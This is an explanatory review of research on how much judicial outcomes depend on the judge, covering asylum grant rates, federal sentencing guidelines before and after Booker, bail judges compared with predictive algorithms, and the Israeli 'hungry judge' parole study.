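Some of the differences between judges are associated with their previous work. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted 48% of claims, compared with 31% for judges who had worked there for eleven years or more. Judges who had worked for non-profit organisations granted 55%. Enforcement work may make people more sceptical of applicants, or sceptical people may be more likely to choose it.

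Female judges granted 54% of claims and male judges 37%. The difference remained after adjusting for previous jobs, but the pattern does not hold for everyone who decides asylum claims. Among the asylum officers who consider affirmative claims first, men granted claims slightly more often than women (44% against 41%). In GAO's later data, female judges granted defensive claims at 1.4 times the rate of male judges, but there was no clear difference for affirmative claims.

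The appointing president's party predicts immigration judges' decisions less well than federal judges' decisions. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found no statistically significant association between party and asylum decisions. In GAO's analysis of affirmative claims, judges appointed under Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama granted asylum at indistinguishable rates, while judges appointed under earlier presidents of both parties generally granted it more often. Party might matter less because the Attorney General chooses immigration judges without the ideological contest that surrounds the selection of federal judges, though neither study tested this.

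Raman, Vera and Manna (2022), in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, looked instead at the political climate in which judges decide cases. They analysed nearly six million immigration court proceedings, grouping them by the applicant's nationality, the court and a five-year period. For each decision, they calculated the share of similar cases that ended the other way when a different party held the presidency or the state had voted differently. They call this share "partisanship", although it doesn't take the judge's own party into account. They also calculated how often other judges in the group reached the same result.

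In the paper's abstract, the two scores together explain 58.54% of the variation in decisions, and the conclusion is that outcomes depend mostly on politics and the judge rather than on the merits. Elsewhere in the paper, the same figure refers to partisanship alone. Neither version can support the conclusion, because the data contain no information about the merits.

The partisanship score can also be high when politics has no effect. If judges refuse 90% of a certain group of claims under every president, any grant in that group will score 0.9 simply because grants are rare. Even a real change in grant rates after an election might reflect new laws or a different mix of applicants. Raman and colleagues cite separate research linking the administration in power to judges' removal orders, so political influence is plausible, but their own scores measure it poorly.

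### Political control over who decides

The Attorney General can also influence outcomes by choosing who decides the cases. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, reviews immigration judges' rulings, and the Attorney General can appoint and remove its members and overrule its decisions. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues report that in 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft announced that he would reduce the board from 23 positions to 11. He removed five members appointed under President Clinton, and a sixth resigned when she saw that she would not be kept.

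Ashcroft removed members without regard to seniority. According to Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, they were the ones who disagreed with him most, and they had come from private immigration practice, advocacy and teaching. Those who stayed had mostly worked for the federal government. Appeals had usually required three members, but the same administration made it routine for one member to decide them and allowed that member to uphold many rulings without giving reasons. When immigration judges disagreed about similar claims, the applicants who lost were now less likely to have several people review the decision.

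## How much does a sentence depend on the judge, and did guidelines help?

An asylum judge grants or denies asylum, but a federal judge sentencing an offender can choose among probation, fines and prison terms of many lengths. Until 1987, judges could pick almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and appeals courts rarely reviewed the choice. Congress then had a commission write detailed guidelines to make judges' sentences more similar. In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the guidelines. Researchers can therefore compare judges under three sets of rules.

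### Fifty judges and the same twenty files

Some of the best evidence from before the guidelines comes from an experiment that federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont (the Second Circuit) ran on themselves. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes how fifty judges sentenced the same defendants on paper. Every week for six weeks, the judges received five presentence reports, in which probation officers describe the crime and the offender's background. The organisers chose the first twenty from real files to represent the circuit's ordinary work, and changed the names and dates.

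In an extortion case, the harshest judge gave 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient gave 3 years. In a bank robbery case, sentences ranged from 5 to 18 years. A few eccentric judges do not explain these ranges, because in both cases at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six gave 5 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. Even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, they disagreed about prison in 12 cases.

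Partridge and Eldridge also checked whether some judges were consistently harsher than others. For 13 of the cases, they ranked the judges from 1 (harshest) to 50 and averaged each judge's ranks. A judge who was always in the middle would average 25.5, and 29 of the 50 judges came within three points of that. But 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient.

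Level noise was therefore a small part of the disagreement, roughly a tenth by an estimate from the published ranks. Ranks from 1 to 50 have a variance of about 208, and the judges' average ranks have a variance of about 36. Some of that 36 is due to chance, because thirteen cases are too few for a judge's variation from case to case to average out. Removing the chance variation leaves about 22 of the 208. The rest of the disagreement is pattern noise and occasion noise, which the experiment cannot separate because each judge saw each file only once. Ranks also ignore the size of the gaps between sentences, so the share might differ if measured in years.

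Experience did not seem to reduce disagreement, since judges with more than five years on the bench disagreed about as much as newer ones. In ten further files, Partridge and Eldridge gave half the judges a version with one fact changed, such as whether the defendant was addicted to heroin or had pleaded guilty. Judges sometimes disagreed about how much such a fact should count, but settling those disagreements would hardly have narrowed the range of sentences. Each judge may still have had a rational and consistent approach to sentencing, but if so, there were several different approaches among them.

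Partridge and Eldridge thought it made little difference that the sentences were hypothetical, because experienced judges dealing with familiar crimes disagreed as widely as the rest. In real cases, parole reduced the effect of such disagreements. In the extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, but the time before the offender could first seek parole ranged only from 1 year to 6 years and 8 months. However, parole could not undo a decision to imprison someone whom another judge would have put on probation.

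Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, surveyed 208 federal judges across the country. According to *Noise*, the judges considered sixteen hypothetical cases and unanimously favoured prison in only three. The disagreement was evidently not limited to New York and its neighbours.

### How the guidelines work

Judge Marvin Frankel, who helped organise the Second Circuit experiment, had called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claims to follow the rule of law. Liberals in Congress objected to unequal treatment, and conservatives also thought many judges were too lenient. In 1984, they together passed the Sentencing Reform Act, which created the US Sentencing Commission. Its guidelines took effect in November 1987. Congress also abolished parole, so offenders would serve roughly the sentence the judge announced.

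The guidelines centre on a grid with 43 rows for offence levels and 6 columns for categories of criminal record. The box where an offender's row and column meet gives a range of months. Except for the shortest sentences, the top of the range can be at most 25% above the bottom. For example, a range that starts at 63 months ends at 78.

At first, judges had to sentence within the range unless they gave a written reason for departing from it, which an appeals court could review. They could also go below the range for a defendant who had helped prosecute others, but only if the prosecutor asked.

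### Did the guidelines bring judges closer together?

Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared judges in courts that assigned cases at random. In 1986–87, just before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by 4.9 months, or 17%. In 1988–93, they differed by 3.9 months, or 11%. The gap shrank more in percentage terms because the average sentence rose. The figures imply an increase from about 29 months to about 35, including defendants who received no prison time.

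Hofer and colleagues used the same approach and concluded that the guidelines had achieved "modest but meaningful success". According to Yang (2013), *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, they found that the judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. These percentages look trivial partly because crimes differ so much in seriousness and partly because variance uses squared differences. If the standard deviation of all sentences in a court were 50 months, a share of 2.32% would mean that the judges' averages had a standard deviation of 50 × √0.0232, or 7.6 months, and a share of 1.24% would mean 5.6 months.

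Hofer and colleagues found that some types of case showed no improvement, or improved only in some cities. Some differences between regions grew, particularly in drug trafficking cases.

Both studies compare judges' averages, so neither measures pattern noise, which probably made up much of the disagreement in the Second Circuit. The guidelines might have reduced pattern noise more than level noise, since they tell every judge how much weight to give each fact. The General Accounting Office (as GAO was then called) compared similar cases, but Hofer and colleagues point out that its method was likely to favour the guidelines whatever their real effect. It sorted old and new cases by the scores that the guidelines would give them, and found that sentences varied significantly less under the guidelines in 57 of 58 groups. But judges in the earlier period had never seen those scores and weighed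 the facts differently.

The Commission's guidelines may have reduced differences in announced sentences more than differences in time served, which the parole authorities' own guidelines had already reduced before 1987. Congress was also passing mandatory minimum sentences during these years, especially for drug crimes, and these may explain part of the reduction.

### What happened after *Booker*?

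In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. Judges must still calculate the guideline range, but they may sentence outside it. Two decisions in 2007 gave them more freedom. *Gall* required appeals courts to defer to trial judges who sentence outside the range, and *Kimbrough* let judges reject a guideline because they disagree with the policy behind it.

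Yang describes an early study by Ryan Scott of ten judges in Boston. In cases with no mandatory minimum, the average sentences of the lenient and harsh judges came to differ by more than two years. Some judges went below the guideline range about as often as before *Booker* (in around 16% of cases), while others did so in as many as 53%.

Yang examined the question nationwide. In her 2013 draft, being assigned to a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. Her 2014 article, which covers almost 400,000 defendants, also concludes that the differences between judges doubled. Judges who joined the bench after *Booker* seemed less attached to the guidelines than those who had sentenced under the mandatory system.

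After *Booker* and the 2007 decisions, the gap between judges seems to have been larger in months than before the 1987 guidelines, but smaller as a share of the average sentence. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, two judges drawn at random differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average. Yang's figures then correspond to gaps of about 2.9 months before *Booker* and 6.0 months after the 2007 decisions, while Anderson and colleagues found a gap of 4.9 months before the guidelines. But sentences had grown longer by then. Six months is about 13% of the 47-month average in Cohen and Yang's data on federal sentences, compared with 17% before the guidelines. The comparison is rough, because Anderson and colleagues also allowed for acquittals and dismissed cases.

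The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) follows the trend to 2017, covering 143,589 cases and 413 judges in 30 cities. For each case, the Commission calculated the percentage by which the sentence was above or below the bottom of the guideline range. For example, a sentence of 39 months where the range started at 63 counts as −38.1%. The Commission then averaged these percentages for each judge and compared judges in the same city.

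| | January 2005 to December 2007 | December 2007 to September 2011 | October 2011 to September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judges | 18.2 points | 23.7 points | 27.6 points |
| Average standard deviation among a city's judges | 5.8 points | 7.7 points | 8.3 points |

Most of the rise in the standard deviation came after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, which fits Yang's findings. It fell in five of the 30 cities. In Oklahoma City, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges fell from 32.1 points to 6.9, while in Philadelphia it was 63.8 points in the last period. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inter-District Report* (2020) found that differences between federal districts also grew after *Booker*.

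None of this proves that the Supreme Court's decisions caused the change. Rhodes, Kling and colleagues (2015) caution in *Federal Sentencing Disparity* that the effect of *Booker* is hard to establish without a randomised experiment. Judges retired and the mix of crimes changed during the same years. Still, the gap between judges shrank when the rules became binding and grew when they became advisory, so the rules probably had some effect.

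### Why do the figures look so different?

The newest of these comparisons, TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* (2021), looks more alarming. It covers 873 judges in 159 courthouses from 2016 to 2020. In half of the courthouses, the judges' highest and lowest median sentences differed by at least 16 months. In Philadelphia, one judge's median was zero and another's was 64 months.

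Most of the contrast with Yang's figures comes from comparing the two most extreme judges instead of a typical pair. The Commission's results allow both comparisons. In the latest period, a city's harshest and most lenient judges differed by 27.6 points on average, or about 17 months for a crime whose guideline range starts at 60 months. The standard deviation was 8.3 points, which implies that two judges drawn at random would differ by about 9.4 points, or under 6 months for the same crime. These gaps are close to TRAC's 16 months and Yang's 6, so the sources conflict much less than their headline figures suggest.

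As in the immigration courts, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges tends to be wider where there are more judges. A blog post from Marquette University Law School made this point about an earlier TRAC ranking. The typical gap therefore depends on whether one counts judges or courthouses. In TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done*, which covers 2014 to 2018, half of the judges served in courthouses where the highest and lowest average sentences differed by at least 23 months. If each courthouse counts once, the median gap was between 12 and 18 months.

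TRAC now prefers medians because a few very long sentences cannot distort them. But medians can exaggerate a small difference between judges. Suppose two judges each sentence ten similar defendants, and every defendant gets either probation or 60 months in prison. The first judge imprisons four and the second imprisons six. Their median sentences are 0 and 60 months, while their averages are 24 and 36 months. Medians can also hide differences. TRAC found seven courthouses where every judge had the same median sentence, but those judges could still have disagreed about the most and least serious cases.

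TRAC compares the sentences themselves and relies on random assignment to make caseloads similar. The Commission also adjusts for the seriousness of each case by measuring how far the sentence falls from the guideline range. It leaves out about half of all cases, including many in which a mandatory minimum or a prosecutor's request largely determined the sentence. Its figures therefore measure how judges use their discretion better than TRAC's do, but they are less useful for estimating how much the judge matters to an average defendant. The adjustment may also miss some leniency, since judges help decide the facts that set the range.

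### The case against binding guidelines

Critics object that binding guidelines make judges treat different offenders alike. Comparing judges with one another cannot detect this problem, because if every judge gave every robber five years, the differences between judges would disappear however much the robbers differed. Anderson and colleagues accept that the guidelines may have produced "unwarranted uniformity", but they did not try to measure it.

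People disagree about which differences between offenders should affect their sentences. Hofer and colleagues give the example of an offender with young children. Many people would want to keep a mother out of prison for her children's sake, but a childless offender who had committed the same crime might consider that unfair.

Many judges came to dislike the mandatory system. In 1987 Stephen Trott, then a senior Justice Department official, urged the Commission to leave judges little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge, and wrote that "the cure is worse than the disease". In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges said the advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the mandatory ones. Judges know more than anyone about the cases that a grid handles badly, but they may value their freedom too, so the survey is weak evidence that sentences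 became fairer under the advisory guidelines.

Discretion lets a judge fit the sentence to the person, but if judges disagree about what fits as widely as they did in the Second Circuit experiment, the sentence still depends heavily on who the judge is. Guidelines that allow some exceptions give up some of this tailoring to make sentences depend less on the judge.

Another objection is that binding rules transfer power from judges to prosecutors. When the charge and a few facts determine the sentence, the prosecutor who chooses the charge has a large say in the sentence. Anderson and colleagues describe how one prosecutor might bring a charge with a ten-year minimum while another charges the same person in a way that leads to five years. Rhodes and colleagues add that prosecutors and defence lawyers may manipulate the facts they present, either to bind the judge or to avoid a mandatory minimum.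 Much of this bargaining is hidden from the public, unlike a judge's decision.

Yang's results support the concern about prosecutors, but they mainly involve mandatory minimums, which Congress sets and which still bind judges after *Booker*. She found that prosecutors seemed to apply these minimums selectively, depending on which judge had the case. They could file a new indictment with a more serious charge after learning that the judge was lenient. Yang therefore warns that taking discretion away from judges may not address much of the disparity that prosecutors create. Defenders of guidelines can reply that prosecutors also chose the charges before 1987. None of these studies measured whether the total disparity, from prosecutors and judges together, rose or fell.

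Finally, a binding rule can impose the same mistake on everyone. If we assume for the sake of argument that there is a right average sentence, the error equation from *Noise* shows how easily this could outweigh a gain in consistency. The gaps that Anderson and colleagues found correspond to standard deviations of about 4.3 months before the guidelines and 3.5 months after. The guidelines therefore reduced noise² from about 18.9 to 12.0, or by about 7. If judges had been right on average before, a shift of only 2.6 months in the average sentence would add as much bias² as the guidelines removed in noise². The average actually rose by about 6 or 7 months.

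This does not show that the guidelines made sentencing worse. Some of the rise came from mandatory minimums and perhaps from a change in the mix of crimes. The old average may also have been too low, and the calculation leaves out any reduction in pattern noise.

Federal law punished crack cocaine more harshly than the same amount of powder, a rule that may have been mistaken. Anderson and colleagues do not count this as disparity, because every judge applied the same rule, but they accept that it may be disproportionate. Hofer and colleagues report that the gap in average sentences between white offenders and Black and Hispanic ones grew after the guidelines took effect. Studies that adjusted for legally relevant facts generally found little or no effect of race. But if a drug rule is itself unfair, adjusting for the type of drug hides that unfairness.

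The Commission can find a mistake in written rules and correct it for every judge at once, which it can't do with hundreds of judges' private opinions. Advisory guidelines may also make mistakes easier to spot, because judges can show their disagreement by departing from them. In Oklahoma City, average sentences went from 0.7% below the bottom of the guideline range in 2005–07 to 19.3% below it in 2011–17, while the differences between the city's judges shrank by more than three-quarters. They moved away from the guidelines together, which suggests that judges can agree closely without binding rules.

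## Where outcomes can be checked, how often are judges wrong?

A bail decision, unlike most rulings, depends largely on a prediction that researchers can check. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, mainly by predicting whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. When the judge releases someone, court and police records later show what happened.

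A single outcome is weak evidence that a judge was wrong, because a defendant with a 10% risk of missing court will sometimes miss it. With thousands of cases, researchers can test whether a judge jails the riskier defendants and releases the safer ones. They have found that many judges make mistakes about the highest-risk and lowest-risk defendants, but the evidence is mixed on how much an algorithm would help.

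### Threshold and ranking

A bail decision combines a ranking of defendants by risk with a threshold, the level of risk above which the judge jails people. The threshold depends on values. Let r be the chance that a defendant will miss court, R the harm of releasing someone who then misses court, and D the harm of jailing someone who would have appeared. Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of r × R, and jailing has an expected cost of (1 − r) × D. Release is therefore the better choice when

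r < D / (D + R)

A judge who considers a missed court date and an unnecessary jailing equally bad will release anyone whose risk of missing court is below 50%. If the judge thinks a missed court date is four times as bad, that cutoff drops to 20%. Data on defendants can't show which cutoff is right.

A ranking, by contrast, can be mistaken. Suppose five defendants have risks of missing court of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Judge A jails only the riskiest, and judge B jails the three riskiest. They disagree about two defendants, but both have ranked all five correctly. Judge C also jails one person, but chooses the defendant with the 10% risk. C can expect 1.4 missed appearances among the four people released, compared with 1.0 for A.

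The difference between A and B is level noise, and the difference between A and C is pattern noise, which doesn't show up in their jailing rates because the two rates are equal.

### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Estimating this from released defendants of the same age and criminal record ignores anything else the judge noticed. For example, a judge might jail one of two men with identical records because that man had talked about leaving the country.

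Random assignment helps because lenient judges release some of the people whom strict judges would jail. Suppose two judges receive similar groups of 100 defendants. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 miss court, and the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. If the lenient judge had released everyone, between 18 and 28 people would have missed court, depending on what the 10 jailed defendants did. The strict judge's group should have about the same total. Subtracting the 9 known cases leaves between 9 and 19 among the 40 people the strict judge jailed, so between 22.5% and 47.5% of them would have missed court.

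The other obstacle is that judges may care about more than risk. Judge C might know that the 50% defendant is riskier but want to release him because he is young. Bail suits this research better than sentencing because the law usually requires judges to consider the defendant's risk, not what punishment the crime deserves, though they may still weigh other things.

### Judges against an algorithm in New York

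The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is a 2018 study of New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. Kleinberg's team trained an algorithm to predict defendants' behaviour from recorded facts about them. The algorithm builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

Kleinberg's team found that the extra people jailed by strict judges came from across the range of predicted risk. If strict judges differed from lenient ones only in how much risk they accepted, those extra people would be the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges release. The judges also distinguished poorly between high-risk and very high-risk defendants. They seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge, releasing risky people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people accused of serious offences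 as dangerous.

The team trained a second algorithm to copy the judges' decisions instead of predicting what defendants would do. Its decisions also led to less crime than the judges' own. This algorithm reproduces the judges' usual habits but leaves out much of their case-to-case variation, which suggests that the variation was making their decisions worse.

In the team's simulations, releasing defendants with the lowest predicted risk first could cut crime (here mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

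These simulations assume that the algorithm's ranking determines every decision, but in practice judges can overrule a risk score. They also rely on assumptions about how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved if released, which can't be learned from random assignment. Kleinberg's team tried several such assumptions. The gains also held up when the team allowed for judges having other aims related to defendants' jobs or marriages.

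But the main comparison pools the judges. Rambachan (2022) points out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that a pooled comparison can show mistakes only if all the judges have the same preferences and the same kind of unrecorded information, and if those preferences do not vary with the defendant's characteristics.

### How many judges make predictable mistakes?

Rambachan's own test relaxes these assumptions. It examines each judge separately, and the judge may use any threshold and have any unrecorded information about risk. The threshold may differ between groups of defendants, such as younger and older ones. Within each group, the test looks for cases that the judge ranked in the wrong order.

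Suppose a judge releases some young defendants with high predicted risk, and 45% of them miss court. She also jails some young defendants with low predicted risk, and the bounds from random assignment show that at most 25% of them would have missed court. Her risk threshold for jailing young defendants would have to be at most 25% to justify jailing the second group and at least 45% to justify releasing the first, so no single threshold can explain both choices.

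*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports results for the city's 25 busiest judges, who decided 243,118 of the study's cases from 2008 to 2013.

| What may affect the judge's threshold | Judges who fail the test | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics of the defendant | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
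| Race | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 (56%) | 8 (32%) |

Race appears in the table so that the test does not confuse racial preference with poor prediction.

Rambachan and Ludwig conclude that at least 20% of these judges make systematic mistakes in predicting who will miss court. The true share is probably higher. If none of the 25 judges made such mistakes, only one or two would probably fail the uncorrected test by chance, but at least 12 did. A judge can also make mistakes and still pass, because she passes if unrecorded information could justify her choices, even if she didn't have that information.

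But a judge might fail the test because of a preference it does not allow for. For example, she might be reluctant to jail people with small children. If those people miss court more often, she would appear to misjudge their risk when she was only being merciful. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several assumptions about preferences for this reason, but no data set records everything a judge might care about.

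The share of judges who fail also depends on the outcome they are supposed to predict. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct, at least 64% failed. When they treated missed court dates, violent crime and non-violent crime as separate outcomes, the figure was again at least 20%.

The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the riskiest fifth or the safest fifth. The judges responded too little to the difference in risk between these groups. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at defendants in the middle of the risk range, they detected no mistakes by any judge.

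How much an algorithm could help depends on which decisions it replaces. According to Rambachan, using an algorithm only for defendants at the extremes, and only in place of judges who failed the test, does at least as well as those judges and can improve the result by up to 20%. The result is measured by combining missed court dates with the amount of jailing, assuming the worst case consistent with the data. Letting the algorithm make all of those judges' decisions could make the result up to 25% worse, depending on how harmful one considers unnecessary jailing. So the judges' mistakes do not imply that the algorithm would decide every case better.

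These results describe the system before New York changed its bail rules in 2019. The 25 busiest judges may also differ from the other 240 in the data.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In many American courts, the judge sees a risk score and can ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied such a system in a large mid-Atlantic city. To separate how judges rank defendants by risk from how many they release, they compared misconduct under each judge with what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. A judge who overrules the algorithm only to release more people will do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison. If she does better or worse, she must be ranking defendants differently.

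Angelova and colleagues still had to estimate how many jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released, so they extrapolated from how misconduct rates vary with judges' release rates. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, 14% of those released misbehave when judges release 80%, and 16% do when judges release 90%. A straight line through these points implies that 18% would misbehave if a judge released everyone.

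The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15% of the usual rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate. Nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin to decide which recommendations to overrule.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were spread evenly across the range from strict to lenient, so a judge's release rate did not predict her skill. They resembled their colleagues in politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study covered 62 judges, so this group has only about six members and any description of it is tentative.

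The skilled and less skilled judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, but used other information differently. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also showed a form of occasion noise, becoming more likely to jail low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges emphasised mental health, drug use and money.

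Angelova and colleagues also trained an algorithm to imitate the judges, using only the facts that the original algorithm had. The imitation did better than the less skilled judges, as in New York, but worse than the skilled ones. Judges can therefore improve a decision by departing from their usual pattern if they have noticed something relevant, but for most of these judges, doing so only added noise.

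Researchers can use the same methods to study discrimination. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of judges' decisions.

### A randomised trial of a risk score

These estimates suggest that better use of algorithms could reduce mistakes, but the first randomised trial of a risk score in court found no significant improvement. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine facts about the defendant. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported the results in 2023, and Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the trial further in 2025.

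A judge saw the risk score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, decisions followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time when the judge saw it. But across 1,891 cases, showing the score did not significantly change how often the court was too lenient with people who went on to reoffend, or too harsh with people who did not. This held for both sexes and across racial groups.

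The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the frequency of the main outcomes at close to 30%. With about 945 cases in each half, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. An improvement of 2.4 points, equal to the average harm from overrides in Angelova and colleagues' study, would probably not have been statistically significant.

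Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise a problem that more cases would not solve. Only one judge took part, and the analysis assumed that seeing the score in one case did not affect decisions in others. But a judge who sees the score in only half of her cases might ignore it to treat everyone alike, or she might learn which defendants tend to score highly and apply that knowledge when the score is missing. Either would make decisions in the two halves more similar, so the trial may be a poor guide to what would happen if judges saw the score in every case.

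Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the score's recommendations with the decisions judges made without it. The score misclassified more defendants and recommended cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended, which suggests it was harsher than necessary.

This does not contradict the New York findings, partly because the algorithms were different. Kleinberg's team built theirs from the city's own records, while the Wisconsin score is a simple points system. A review of six pretrial scores, including this one, compared defendants who went on to misbehave with defendants who did not, and found that the one who misbehaved had the higher score in about 64% to 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

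The Wisconsin comparison tests the score's threshold as well as its ranking. Even a score that ranks defendants better than the judge does will recommend cash bail for too many people if its threshold is too low. The court could correct that by raising the threshold, without changing the ranking.

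## Do hunger, fatigue, weather and mood change rulings?

Some bail judges jailed more low-risk people after another defendant's arrest for a violent crime. That arrest was an extraneous factor, one the law gives no weight. Researchers have reported many others, including tiredness, hot weather and football results. If these influences are real, they produce occasion noise.

The most famous claim of this kind is the "hungry judge" effect, from a study of Israeli parole hearings. People often cite it as a reason to let algorithms help with legal decisions, since algorithms don't get hungry. The pattern in the parole data seems real, but its size is uncertain and there is little evidence that hunger causes it.

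### The Israeli parole study

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges, advised by a criminologist and a social worker, led two parole boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. About 78% of the rulings were on parole, and the rest were on matters such as removing a tracking device or moving to another prison.

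A judge ruled on 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two food breaks, a late-morning snack and lunch, divided the day into three sessions. At the start of a session, about 65% of rulings favoured the prisoner. The share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a break. Each of the eight judges was more likely to rule favourably at the start of a session than at the end.

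The prisoners' recorded circumstances did not explain the fall. Among men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier prison term, those heard in the first three places in a session won 52% to 63% of the time, depending on how long they had served, while those heard in the last three won 9% to 27%. Prisoners at the start of a session had committed slightly more serious crimes on average, which should have hurt their chances.

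Danziger and colleagues suggested that the cause was mental depletion. In this theory, making decisions uses up a limited mental resource, which rest, food or a better mood can restore. A depleted judge would prefer the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings did seem to take more work, averaging 7.4 minutes and 90 written words, compared with 5.2 minutes and 47 words for unfavourable ones.

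The study did not measure hunger, mood or tiredness, and it could not separate the effect of food from the effect of rest because the judges ate in every break. Kahneman, who edited the paper for the journal, was less cautious in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he wrote, "Both fatigue and hunger probably play a role" (quoted in Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta, 2019, *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*).

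The fall to nearly zero also overstates what happened in most sessions. It appears when the graph includes the first 95% of cases in each session, but few sessions had enough cases to reach the last positions on the graph. When the graph includes only 80% of the cases, the fall is about 45 percentage points instead of 65.

Danziger and colleagues also counted postponements as refusals. Postponements made up 48% of the refusals, or about 31% of all rulings, and the board usually looked at the case again about a month later. Some of the decline may therefore come from judges putting off difficult cases near the end of a session. A postponement still makes the prisoner wait, but it is less serious than a final refusal.

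### Was the order of cases random?

The study can show that breaks affect rulings only if the strength of a case was unrelated to its place in the session. Danziger and colleagues thought the two were unrelated because a case's place usually depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. The judge chose when to take a break but did not know the details of the next case.

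Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed this. They examined data from the original study and another 227 decisions from 12 hearing days, and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including three lawyers and a parole judge. They reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners were also less likely to win, so a session would tend to end with refusals even if the judge never got tired.

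This could explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it. If lawyers were the only cause, the success rate could fall only from the rate for prisoners with lawyers to the rate for those without. To produce the whole decline, prisoners with lawyers would have to win about 65% of the time and those without almost never.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not say whether the decline became smaller. They also denied that the order of cases depended on the prison, but they had data on this for only five of the 50 days.

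### A judge who plans her time

Glöckner proposed another explanation, in which the judge is never tired and the cases arrive in random order. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to leave the favourable ones until afterwards. He tested the idea with a computer simulation:

1. Create 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserve a favourable ruling, as in the real data.
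2. Give each case a length. Favourable cases average 7.37 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.21, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes around each average.
3. Hear the cases in order, with a limit of 60 minutes per session.
4. If the next case would go over the limit, end the session and start the next session with that case.

The share of favourable rulings in the simulation starts at about 45% and falls steeply towards the end of the session. To see why, suppose five minutes remain and the next case could be any of 100 typical ones, 36 favourable and 64 unfavourable. About 4 of the favourable cases and 29 of the unfavourable ones would fit into the time left, so a case heard in that time has only about a 13% chance of being favourable. Of the 67 cases that would not fit, about 32 are favourable, so a postponed case has a 48% chance of being favourable when it opens the next session.

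The judge needs only a rough idea of how long the case will take, not how she will rule. She might estimate the length from the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer. But Danziger and colleagues say that a clerk presented the details only when the prisoner appeared, so even a rough estimate may have been hard to make.

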